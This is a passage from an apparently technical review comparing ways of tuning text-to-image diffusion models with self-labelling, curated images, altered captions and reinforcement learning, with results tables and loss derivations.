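| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | None | 20.62 | −0.01 | 26.21 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | About 800,000 | 21.07 | 0.21 | 26.57 |
| | Seed set only | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.07 | 26.38 |
| | SAIL, round 1 | 50,000 | 20.89 | 0.11 | 26.49 |
| | SAIL, round 2 | 50,000 | 20.95 | 0.17 | 26.65 |
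| | SAIL, round 3 | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.23 | 26.75 |
| SDXL | None | None | 22.13 | 0.69 | 26.80 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | About 800,000 | 22.59 | 0.93 | 27.27 |
| | Seed set only | 50,000 | 22.40 | 0.87 | 27.08 |
| | SAIL, round 1 | 50,000 | 22.53 | 0.94 | 27.21 |
| | SAIL, round 2 | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.98 | 27.32 |

Ordinary DPO on the seed set alone, a random 6% of the comparisons, achieved 40% of Diffusion-DPO's PickScore gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 59% on SDXL. Self-labelling then raised both figures to more than 80%.

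He et al. write that SAIL consistently outperforms the best existing methods, but their table doesn't fully support this. SAIL leads Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward and HPSv2 but trails it slightly on PickScore, by 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.08 on SDXL. Gaps that small imply that Diffusion-DPO's image would be preferred about 52% of the time, close to a tie. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPO, which trains a step-by-step preference model, also beats SAIL on PickScore (21.20) and aesthetic score (5.68 against 5.49) and ties it on HPSv2.

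PickScore may favour Diffusion-DPO here, because Diffusion-DPO trained on 17 times as many of the Pick-a-Pic users' choices as SAIL did. Human raters could settle which model people prefer, but He and colleagues report only automatic scores.

### What the extra rounds can add

No new human judgement enters after the seed set, so the later rounds can't teach the model anything more about what people like. They can still change the model a great deal. In an idealised version of SAIL, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the implicit reward as the score, there are no human pairs in the mixture, and every round reaches its optimum. Write $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_k$ for the model at the start of a round. The implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$, up to a term that is the same for all images of a prompt, and the DPO solution for the next model is

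$$\pi_{k+1}\;\propto\;\pi_k\,e^{\hat r_k/\beta}\;=\;\pi_k\cdot\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0}$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi_0$ shows that each round squares the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the original's. Suppose the original makes a good and a bad image equally often, and the seed set raises the good one's share to 60%. The odds are then 1.5 to 1. Squaring them three times gives shares of 69%, 84% and 96%. If noise in the seed labels had instead lowered the good image's share to 40%, the same three rounds would reduce it to 31%, 16% and 4%.

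In this ideal case, self-labelling does no more than turn up the strength of what the seed taught. Jiang and colleagues' guidance method does much the same at generation time, with no further training. The real method can do better than plain amplification for three reasons:

- The seed's lessons may carry over to new prompts, which the seed training didn't directly optimise.
- The new pairs consist of the model's own current images, whereas other generators made the Pick-a-Pic images. This improves coverage.
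- A human label records one noisy choice, while the implicit reward draws on patterns across 50,000 of them and may average out some of that noise.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar benefit from ranking new outputs in language models, which they attributed to judging being simpler than generating. That explanation fits SAIL less well because SAIL uses the generator itself as the judge, so there is no simpler rule for the judge to learn.

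He and colleagues also started SAIL from the published Diffusion-DPO model, which had already trained on the full dataset. Two rounds on prompts from another collection, JourneyDB, raised PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27 and ImageReward from 0.21 to 0.43. With the small seed, PickScore also rose by 0.20, from 20.80 to 21.00, so the model with more human labels kept its lead of 0.27. Although the prompts and number of rounds differed, self-labelling appears to add to the value of human labels without replacing them.

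Part of SAIL's improvement may also come from training on the seed pairs again in every round, each time with a new reference model. A run that used only the seed pairs in every round would measure that part.

### Drift and collapse

Removing the human pairs from the mixture made the second round on Stable Diffusion 1.5 worse.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
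| Round 2 with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2 without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

He and colleagues describe two failures behind these numbers. The model overfits to pairs that it already ranks with high confidence, so images generated from different starting noise begin to look alike while the model's own preference scores climb above 90%. The implicit reward also becomes less accurate at predicting human choices, which makes the next round's labels worse. Repeated squaring would produce both failures, since it concentrates the model on fewer images and amplifies any error.

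Much of this doesn't show in the average scores. ImageReward and HPSv2 still rose in the round without human pairs, and only PickScore fell. Scoring images one at a time can't show that a model has started repeating the same image, so a self-training experiment should also measure diversity.

The choice of pairs had a smaller effect. When SAIL paired two random images out of the eight instead of the best and worst, the first round raised ImageReward from 0.072 to 0.106 rather than 0.114. HPSv2 rose only from 26.38 to 26.40, compared with 26.49 when using the best and worst.

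SAIL's changing reference model is another risk because, as with D3PO, nothing limits how far the model moves over the whole run. Kang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current one every 32 updates, and the generator soon lost the ability to produce plausible images. They solved this by freezing the reference model once it had moved a set distance from the original. SAIL updates its reference far less often and keeps training on human pairs, which may explain why three rounds did no visible damage.

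### How small is a seed of 50,000?

The seed set is small only compared with Pick-a-Pic. It contains ten times as many comparisons as the marks D3PO used for hands, and almost 100 times as many as the 512 marks HERO used for each of four tasks. At five seconds per comparison, one person would need about 69 hours to label it.

A seed of 50,000 comparisons is probably also large enough to train an ordinary reward model. ImageReward lost only two percentage points of accuracy when limited to about 1,000 prompts, or roughly 15,000 pairs. He and colleagues present SAIL as a method for cases where a reward model is unavailable or impractical. But a developer with 50,000 suitable comparisons could train a reward model, use it to rank the same eight candidates, and perhaps get better labels.

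By the four-way test, SAIL uses a learned scorer to label its data, since the implicit reward comes from human judgements. Its label count is still more complete than FiFA's, because the 50,000 pairs include all the human judgement behind the scorer. The experiments with 50,000 pairs and the full dataset don't show whether self-labelling would still work after a seed of 500 or 5,000 pairs, where the initial scorer would be weaker and its errors would grow in the same way.

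### Using the model's own images as losers

Self-play methods avoid ranking by treating an image from a dataset as the winner and one from an earlier version of the model as the loser. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the image version, SPIN-Diffusion. It applies a loss like Diffusion-DPO's to Pick-a-Pic's winning images and the model's own images for the same prompts. After each round, the newly trained model generates the next losers and serves as the new reference. In theory, the model stops changing once its images have the same distribution as the winners.

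Updating the opponent was essential. When Yuan and colleagues kept training against the original model instead of moving to the second round, PickScore and HPS fell.

After three rounds, SPIN-Diffusion had a PickScore of 22.00, compared with 21.89 for Yuan and colleagues' own Diffusion-DPO run and 21.45 for ordinary fine-tuning on the winning images. These scores are higher than in other papers because the researchers generated five images per prompt and kept the one with the highest average score from the same four scorers used in the evaluation. The largest gain was in the LAION aesthetic score, which agreed with the human choice in only 51.9% of a sample of the training pairs. *Towards General Preference Alignment* later tested the public model and found that it beat the original model on PickScore for 81% of Pick-a-Pic prompts but on CLIP for only 45%, so its images seem to follow the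 text less closely.

A model's own image isn't always worse than the one in the dataset, so *SePPO* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) adds a check. The method draws the opponent at random from all earlier checkpoints and compares how well the opponent and the current model remove noise from the dataset image. If the opponent does better, the loss treats the opponent's image as another good example. The check is only an indirect sign of quality because it doesn't use the generated image, but removing it lowered PickScore from 21.57 to 20.88. Ignoring the doubtful images worked as well as learning from them, with a score of 21.56, so the benefit comes from not training against good images.

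Zhang and colleagues also ran SePPO on images drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic's winners and losers. All the results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | What it takes from the dataset | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | Nothing | 20.53 | −0.16 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Winners and losers | 20.98 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Winners | 21.32 | 0.52 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | Winners | 21.55 | 0.48 |
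| SePPO | Winners | 21.57 | 0.62 |
| SePPO | Random images, ignoring the choice | 21.33 | 0.52 |

Without any information about which image people chose, SePPO kept 77% of its PickScore gain and 88% of its ImageReward gain. The human choices added a smaller amount. Most of the improvement probably comes from imitating Pick-a-Pic's images, which came from better generators than Stable Diffusion 1.5. Imitation would also explain why ordinary fine-tuning beat Diffusion-DPO in this comparison. If so, self-play may help a state-of-the-art generator much less unless someone can supply images better than its own.

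Both papers describe their methods as needing no paired human preference data. Training needs only one image per prompt, but in the main experiments people had chosen that image from a pair. These choices came from the full Pick-a-Pic dataset, so neither result is evidence that a small number of human choices is enough.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) again uses ranking. Its method, Diff.-NPO, generates eight images per prompt and trains on the best and worst by average rank across five automatic scorers. The same scorers grade the results, so its lead over SPIN-Diffusion and SePPO is weak evidence of better images. More usefully, the paper reports that weighting the original model and the previous version equally as the reference produced an ImageReward score of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for the original alone and 0.81 when the original had a weight of one-ninth. SAIL's DPO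 step uses only the previous version as its reference, so it might also benefit from using both.

### Dropping the human seed

Two other methods from 2026 have the model score its own images without preference labels. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for generating images it could denoise accurately. Their method, SOLACE, raised GenEval from 0.65 to 0.71 and the score for written text from 0.61 to 0.67. In about 3,600 responses, 40 people favoured the tuned model over the original for both visual appeal and match with the prompt. However, when training covered too many denoising steps, the model learned to make textureless images, which are the easiest to denoise. Kim and Cho acknowledge that the reward doesn't align strongly with human preference.

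Lee and colleagues retested the public SOLACE model and found almost no improvement over the original on GenEval (0.692 against 0.687) and none on written text. When they trained a model on the raw denoising score with their own settings, GenEval fell to 0.474. Their alternative, CANDOR, compares the model's error without the prompt to its error with the prompt:

$$D=\log \mathrm{MSE}(\text{no prompt})-\log \mathrm{MSE}(\text{prompt})$$

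Suppose the errors on a simple image are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.18 with it, so $D$, the log of their ratio, is 0.105. If a more complex image doubled both errors, $D$ would stay the same, but the raw score would rank the simple image higher. Among images for the same prompt, $D$ ranked the better one higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on written text. Training on $D$ raised the text score from 0.63 to 0.70 and PickScore from 22.37 to 22.56, which corresponds to a predicted 55% preference for the trained model's images.

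CANDOR rewards images that the prompt helps to explain, which is useful when a model leaves out objects or misspells words. But when people prefer one of two images that follow the prompt equally well, CANDOR has no human judgements from which to learn that preference.

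## Replacing human comparisons with real images or altered captions

People also reveal what they like when they publish a photograph, share a generated picture or write an accurate caption. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train on this material without newly labelled pairs. Most treat an existing image as the winner and create the loser automatically. Some match or beat Diffusion-DPO with only about 500 images, although a learned scorer chose them.

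### Ranking chosen images above the model's own

*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diffusion-DRO, which needs good images but no rejected ones. It borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert examples by assuming they should score higher than the model's own output. Like DPO, it writes the reward as the ratio of a trainable model's probabilities to the reference model's. The trainable model is itself the best generator for that reward, so learning the reward also trains the generator.

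The loss uses the same quantity as Diffusion-DPO, the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's, written $D$:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\max\big\{m,\;D(\bar x_t)-D(x_t)\big\}$$

$\bar x_t$ is an expert image with added noise, $x_t$ is a latent from the model's own denoising, and $m$ is $-0.001$. An example with a gap of $-0.0004$ still counts in full, but one with a gap of $-0.0012$ no longer affects training.

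The second term is meant to push the model away from its own images, but the published settings seem to cancel that push. For the model's own latents, the error is the squared distance between the trained model's prediction and the prediction of the copy that generates the images. Wu, Ruan and colleagues update the copy after every training step, so the two predictions are identical when the next step begins, and the gradient of their squared distance is zero. The generated images then affect only when an example stops counting. This would make the method close to ordinary fine-tuning with a cut-off for each example. A copy that lagged behind the trained model would restore the push.

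The expert images come from Pick-a-Pic v2, so other generators made them. Wu, Ruan and colleagues ignored its human choices, scored about a million images with HPSv2 and kept the top 500. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.68 | 0.18 | 26.88 |
| Diffusion-DPO, full dataset | 21.00 | 0.34 | 27.22 |
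| SPIN-Diffusion | 21.40 | 0.56 | 27.78 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 images | 21.24 | 0.76 | 28.11 |
| The same fine-tuning, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.79 | 28.08 |
| Diffusion-DRO on the 500 images | 21.52 | 0.85 | 28.49 |

Fine-tuning on the 500 images achieved two-thirds of Diffusion-DRO's PickScore gain and 87% of its ImageReward gain. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the choice of images, and the new loss adds less.

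In the human study, 35 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 60 prompts per comparison, and a majority vote decided the winner for each prompt. Diffusion-DRO won 75% of prompts against the original model and 57% against the fine-tuned Diffusion-DPO model. With 60 prompts, the margin of error is about 13 points, so the second result could be due to chance. Majority voting also enlarges small differences. If 55% of people preferred one model's image on every prompt, that model would win about 72% of prompts.

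### Photographs as winners and repainted copies as losers

Chen and colleagues object to generated winners. A winning image in Pick-a-Pic may still have a malformed detail or unnatural colours, because the label only means that the other image was worse. They use professional photographs from HPSv3's dataset instead, and build the training pairs in four steps:

1. Of 25,096 photographs, they keep the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness.
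2. A network called U²-Net finds the region of each photograph that stands out most. An inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 repaints that region from the caption, usually adding visible flaws.
3. They drop pairs in which the photograph's PickScore doesn't exceed the repainted copy's by at least 0.02. This leaves 4,041 pairs.
4. They keep the 512 pairs whose photographs have the highest PickScores.

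The whole process would take about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card, even if every photograph were repainted. The two images in a pair share a background and layout, so the comparison isolates the damage.

Training then has two stages. The first applies Diffusion-DRO's loss with the photographs as expert images, to bring the model closer to photographs in general. The second applies ordinary Diffusion-DPO to the 512 pairs, with the model from the first stage as the reference. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second stage takes 1,000 updates on 256 pairs each, so training uses each pair about 500 times.

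### What 512 pairs achieved

The Stable Diffusion 1.5 results use Pick-a-Pic test prompts, and the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium results use DrawBench. DeQA is an automatic measure of technical image quality.

| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| | 851,000 human-labelled | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
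| | 512 from photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| | 851,000 human-labelled | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| | 512 from photographs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

The two training sets tie on PickScore with the older model. With the newer one, the photograph-trained model scores 0.10 higher, which corresponds to a predicted preference of only 52.5%. Its advantage is much larger on HPSv3, but HPSv3 is not an independent measure here because Ma and colleagues trained it partly on comparisons between photographs and generated images. It may have learned to reward the look of the photographs that Chen and colleagues train on.

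Diffusion-DPO on the full Pick-a-Pic dataset is also a weak baseline. The dataset's images come from generators older than Stable Diffusion 3.5, and training that model on them lowered its DeQA score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FiFA's 5,000 filtered pairs raised PickScore by 0.82 and Diffusion-DRO's 500 generated images raised it by 0.84, compared with 0.39 for the photographs. The three papers used different settings, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The comparison of 512 with 851,000 mostly shows how inefficiently ordinary Diffusion-DPO uses Pick-a-Pic.

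Eighteen people compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on photographs with the original model and with the Diffusion-DPO version on 60 prompts, 15 in each of four styles. The majority again decided each prompt, and the tuned model won both comparisons. Chen and colleagues give separate results for anime and concept art, which training on photographs might be expected to harm. The tuned model beat the original on 11 of 15 prompts in each of these styles. Against Diffusion-DPO, it won 9 of 15 for anime and 10 of 15 for concept art. Across the two styles, the 22 wins in 30 against the original probably reflect a real difference, but the 19 in 30 against Diffusion-DPO could be due to chance.

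### Which parts of the method matter

Chen and colleagues also ran each training stage alone on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Repainted pairs only (stage 2) | 20.74 | 6.11 | 3.93 |
| Photographs only (stage 1) | 20.87 | 6.83 | 3.75 |
| Both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |

The repainted pairs used in the second stage account for nearly all of the gain in technical quality but do little for the preference scores on their own. After the first stage, which uses no repainted images, the model already matches Diffusion-DPO's HPSv3 score. Chen and colleagues think photographs differ too much from the untuned model's output for pairs alone to help. This fits the theory of coverage, since a model learns little from comparisons of images it almost never makes.

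Going from 256 to 512 pairs improved most scores, but adding more helped little. Chen and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. However, they added pairs in order of PickScore, so the larger sets also contained lower-ranked photographs. FiFA's experiment on subset size has the same problem. Chen and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that 512 randomly chosen photographs would be enough.

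The method used to make the losing images had little effect on PickScore. Repainting with stronger models gave scores of 20.96 and 21.05. Generating an entirely new image from the photograph's caption with Stable Diffusion 1.5, instead of repainting, also gave 21.05.

The choice of winning images mattered far more, and photographs were not the best. Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on images from Pick-a-Pic and on popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a website where users share and react to such images.

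| Winning images | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pick-a-Pic images | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Popular Civitai images | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

Training on the Civitai images raised PickScore more than twice as much as training on photographs, and gave the highest scores on every measure. Generated images like these are probably easier for a generator to imitate, and the scoring models were trained mainly on people's choices among generated images. But Civitai users had also singled out these images by reacting to them, so the best result still relies on human feedback, though less direct than Pick-a-Pic's labels. Photographs did better than the Pick-a-Pic images only on technical quality, which the Pick-a-Pic images slightly lowered.

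Damaging the winner also works with images that people have already picked. *SUDO* (2025) did this earlier. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained video models with real clips as winners. PrefLens, the method in *Seeing Through Preferences*, takes the winners of 7,459 human-labelled pairs and makes 100 damaged copies of each with random combinations of changes such as blur, warping and compression. It then uses ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score to choose which copies to keep.

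After DPO training on the original human pairs, SDXL beat its untuned version on only 47% of Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged over five automatic scores. Training on all the damaged copies raised this to 70%, and training on a selection of them raised it to 74%. Three annotators ranked the untuned model, the model trained on human pairs, and the model trained on PrefLens's pairs. They ranked the PrefLens model first for 60% of Pick-a-Pic prompts and each of the other two first for about 20%.

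Most of SDXL's gain on automatic metrics therefore required only the images people had preferred and obvious defects to add to them, without a scorer. The defects must be visible, since making the losing images with AugMix, a gentler set of image changes, reduced SDXL's average win rate to 20%.

### Preferring the right caption

Text Preference Optimisation compares two captions for the same image. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, start from accurately captioned images and ask Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, to change one element of each caption. The change may be to the objects, their properties, their arrangement or the surroundings. For example, the new caption might place something outside a building instead of inside it. The original caption $c^w$ is the winner and the altered one $c^l$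 is the loser.

The derivation follows DPO, but the reward now depends on how probable a caption is for a given image. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the image given the caption, plus a term that depends only on the image. Both captions describe the same image, so that term cancels, just as $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels in ordinary DPO:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c^w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c^w)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c^l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c^l)}\right)$$

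The diffusion version, TDPO, adds noise to the image and compares how well the model removes that noise under each caption. A second version, TKTO, follows Diffusion-KTO and treats the captions as separate good and bad examples. Image quality fell after several hundred updates when there was no limit on the push away from wrong captions, so Xian and colleagues capped that part of the loss.

The cancellation also limits what a model can learn from TDPO. If training makes a beautifully lit image more probable by the same factor under both captions, the difference between the two log-ratios doesn't change, so neither does the loss. TDPO rewards the model only for responding differently to different captions, so the model needs another source for learning qualities that make an image attractive regardless of its caption.

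In the main experiment, the improvement came from fine-tuning. Xian and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on several hundred thousand high-quality images from DALL·E 3, a stronger generator, then applied their loss to 100,000 of them. The table gives the share of PartiPrompts prompts on which each model scored higher than the original, so 50% means no improvement. For the Diffusion-DPO row, the fine-tuned model generated a losing image from each altered caption.

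| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.1% | 73.8% | 63.3% | 52.4% |
| Then Diffusion-DPO | 71.1% | 64.9% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Then TDPO | 74.6% | 78.8% | 70.2% | 57.3% |
| Then TKTO | 73.6% | 77.3% | 70.6% | 57.3% |

Fine-tuning accounted for more than three-quarters of TDPO's margin above 50% on PickScore, but only a third of its margin on CLIP. The caption step thus contributed most to the match between image and prompt, as the formula predicts, although no people judged these images.

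When Xian and colleagues trained on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, TDPO beat the original model's CLIP score on 62.6% of prompts, compared with 58.8% for Diffusion-DPO. But TKTO beat the original model's HPSv2 score on only 71.4% of prompts, compared with 84.4% for Diffusion-KTO, which used the human labels. They suggest that TKTO did worse because it ignores those labels.

Some types of caption edits were more useful for training than others. Leaving out edits to objects lowered TDPO's CLIP result from 57.3% to 55.6%. Leaving out edits to spatial arrangement raised three of TKTO's four results, perhaps because words like "left" are ambiguous when the caption doesn't specify the viewpoint.

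DDSPO, from *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, can train without a curated image collection. It deletes 40% to 70% of the words in each of 200,000 prompts and generates an image from each version. The tuned model learns to stay close to the original model's prediction for the full prompt and to move away from its prediction for the shortened one. Classifier-free guidance also moves away from a prediction made with less text, but DDSPO's training makes the effect permanent.

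DDSPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.48 for Diffusion-DPO on the same images. It also raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's score from 0.71 to 0.74. For visual appeal, a language model rewrote the prompts to describe uglier pictures. SDXL's PickScore then rose from 22.27 to 22.70, close to the 22.71 the method achieved with Pick-a-Pic's human labels. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with the human labels scored slightly higher, at 21.50 compared with 21.35.

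### Curation is a form of human feedback

As Chen and colleagues say, their pipeline is fully automatic and adds no human annotation, but people had already judged the material they started with.

| Method | Human choice behind the images | Part played by a learned scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DRO | App users wrote the prompts; their choices went unused | HPSv2 picked the 500 images |
| Chen and colleagues, photographs | Photographers and photography platforms | PickScore removed weak pairs and picked the final 512 |
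| Chen and colleagues, Civitai | Users' reactions | The same filters |
| Text Preference Optimisation | People who shared and collected DALL·E 3 images | Four automatic metrics picked the best checkpoint |
| DDSPO, prompt matching | None after the original model's training | None |

Under the four-way test, Diffusion-DRO and the main version of Chen and colleagues' method both count as using a learned scorer to select data. Each scorer was trained on more than half a million comparisons, so 500 selected images depend on far more human judgement than one would expect from their number.

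Chen and colleagues measured how much their three filters contribute. Without any of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a PickScore of 20.88, an ImageReward of 0.22 and an HPSv3 score of 6.91. This is slightly ahead of Diffusion-DPO on HPSv3 and DeQA, level on the LAION score, and behind on PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, though Chen and colleagues call the two comparable on most metrics. Restoring only the filter that keeps the top 512 by PickScore raised PickScore to 21.05, ImageReward to 0.32 and HPSv3 to 7.25. The photographs therefore have some value without a learned scorer, but a good part of the improvement depends on using PickScore to select them.

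Even the unfiltered photographs contain human judgement. A professional typically takes many pictures and publishes few, and the photographs in Ma and colleagues' collection had already passed aesthetic criteria. Nobody recorded the rejected pictures, so the 512 photographs can't be converted into a number of human labels, and the result can't show how few judgements are enough. This hardly matters to a developer, because the photographs already exist and the selection adds no labelling cost.

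### Which preferences this material can carry

Photographs are good evidence of what people generally want from realistic pictures, such as plausible light, natural texture and good composition. They may also help teach anatomy with little human labeling. Nearly every photographed hand is correctly formed, but a copy repainted by Stable Diffusion 1.5 often won't be. Pairs like these might replace some of the thousands of marks collected for hands in D3PO, but Chen and colleagues didn't test hands separately.

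Fidelity to the prompt can also be improved without human comparisons, because viewers will agree on whether a caption is right about most objects and properties. Captioned photographs help here too. On DPG-Bench, Chen and colleagues' method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 83.4 to 85.4, compared with 84.7 for Diffusion-DPO.

Neither real images nor altered captions can replace human labels where reasonable people disagree. Photography sites contain both green and snowy mountains, so their photographs can't show which kind a HERO user would mark as good. Wu, Ruan and colleagues suggest using an individual's own top-ranked images as the expert examples. That could work for someone with a large collection of saved pictures, but each saved picture is then a "good" label from that person, so the method still uses human labels.

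Safety rules are even harder to teach with these methods. Pairing a photograph with a damaged copy teaches the model to avoid damage, whatever the picture shows. Training on altered captions may even work against a safety rule, since it makes the model follow every prompt more closely, including harmful ones. Filtering the training data, as Wu, Ruan and colleagues recommend, removes bad examples but doesn't teach the model what to do when a user asks for a harmful image. A developer could train the model to prefer a safe image over an unsafe one for the same prompt, but someone would first have to decide which images are unsafe.

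## Comparisons with reinforcement learning on a reward

Many recent methods for tuning image generators keep the reward model and use reinforcement learning to raise its score. These methods improve automatic scores more than Diffusion-DPO, which trains on a fixed set of human comparisons. But unlike Diffusion-DPO, they usually both use a learned scorer and train on new images from the current model. Few experiments separate the effects of these two differences, and their results conflict on which training method is better.

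### How a score trains the denoising steps

In 2023, two groups independently treated denoising as a chain of decisions and trained it with a policy gradient. Kevin Black and colleagues called their method DDPO, and Fan and colleagues called theirs DPOK. The basic update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

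The update makes each denoising step that led to an image more likely, by an amount that the finished image's reward $r$ determines. The scorer can be any program that returns a number, because no gradient passes through it.

Each step draws the next latent from a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction. Making the step more likely moves the prediction towards the value drawn. Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one number in the latent, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the draw is 0.58. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that prediction is $(0.58-0.50)/0.1^2=8$, and training multiplies it by the reward. A reward of 2 gives 16, which moves the prediction towards 0.58, and a reward of −1 gives −8, which moves it away.

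*Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes policy gradients as imitating the random noise that preceded a high score. Most of that noise is unrelated to the score, and its effect cancels out only over many images. The same is true of D3PO, which gives every step equal credit.

### Flow-GRPO

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are flow-matching models, which normally add no noise while generating. Each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so there are no random steps to make more or less likely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by adding noise at every step and correcting the direction of travel to compensate:

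$$dx_t=\Big[v_\theta(x_t,t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity the network predicts, $\sigma_t$ scales the added noise $dw$, and the second term in the brackets is the correction. In theory, the latents at each noise level have the same distribution as without the added noise, although individual paths differ. Too little noise slowed learning because the images were too alike, and too much noise ruined the images.

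The other half of the method is GRPO, which comes from work on language models. PickScore gives most images scores between 20 and 23, so the basic gradient would make even bad paths more likely. GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt and replaces each reward with its advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 21.2, 21.6, 22.0 and 22.4, the average is 21.8, the standard deviation is 0.45, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the two higher-scoring paths more likely and the other two less likely.

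Liu and colleagues used groups of 24. They also cut the number of denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training, which made training over four times as fast. The 10-step images had visible colour drift and blurred details, but GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better. After training, users still generate images with 40 steps.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. GenEval accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95, and accuracy at rendering text in images rose from 0.59 to 0.92. With PickScore as the reward, the average PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31.

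The first two rewards don't use human preferences. An object detector checks GenEval images, and the text reward counts spelling errors. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads "OPEN" and the image shows "OPEM", one of the four letters is wrong and the reward is 0.75. For goals that a program can check this well, a developer needs neither new human labels nor a preference model.

The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, with the test prompts removed, so part of the gain may reflect practice on that kind of prompt. In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, and accuracy still rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Training on two to four objects also raised accuracy at drawing five or six from 0.13, but only to 0.48.

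### Faster successors

Generating images takes the largest share of Flow-GRPO's compute. A group of 24 images with 10 steps each requires 240 network predictions, or 480 with classifier-free guidance. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) identifies these complete denoising runs as the bottleneck. It also describes Pro-GRPO's finding that images for the same prompt often receive nearly equal rewards, which leaves little to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards enlarges the small differences between them but doesn't make those differences more meaningful.

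*OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed by training on images from earlier versions of the model, weighted to correct for their mismatch with the current version. *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (2026) changes which prompts are used in training. It reached 0.96 on GenEval, compared with 0.94 for a Flow-GRPO model that the same researchers trained on eight GPUs. GenEval can no longer distinguish the methods well when scores are this high.

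The largest change came from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, who dropped the policy gradient. Their method generates images with any sampler, converts each image's reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and discards the denoising path. It then adds fresh noise to the finished image, as Diffusion-DPO does, and trains on

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert v_\theta^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^--v\rVert^2\big]$$

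where $v$ is the correct direction for that image and noise. The two predictions $v_\theta^+=v_{\mathrm{old}}+\beta(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}})$ and $v_\theta^-=v_{\mathrm{old}}-\beta(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}})$ mirror each other around the model that generated the images. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best prediction for a noisy latent:

$$v_\theta=v_{\mathrm{old}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2r-1)(v-v_{\mathrm{old}})\big]$$

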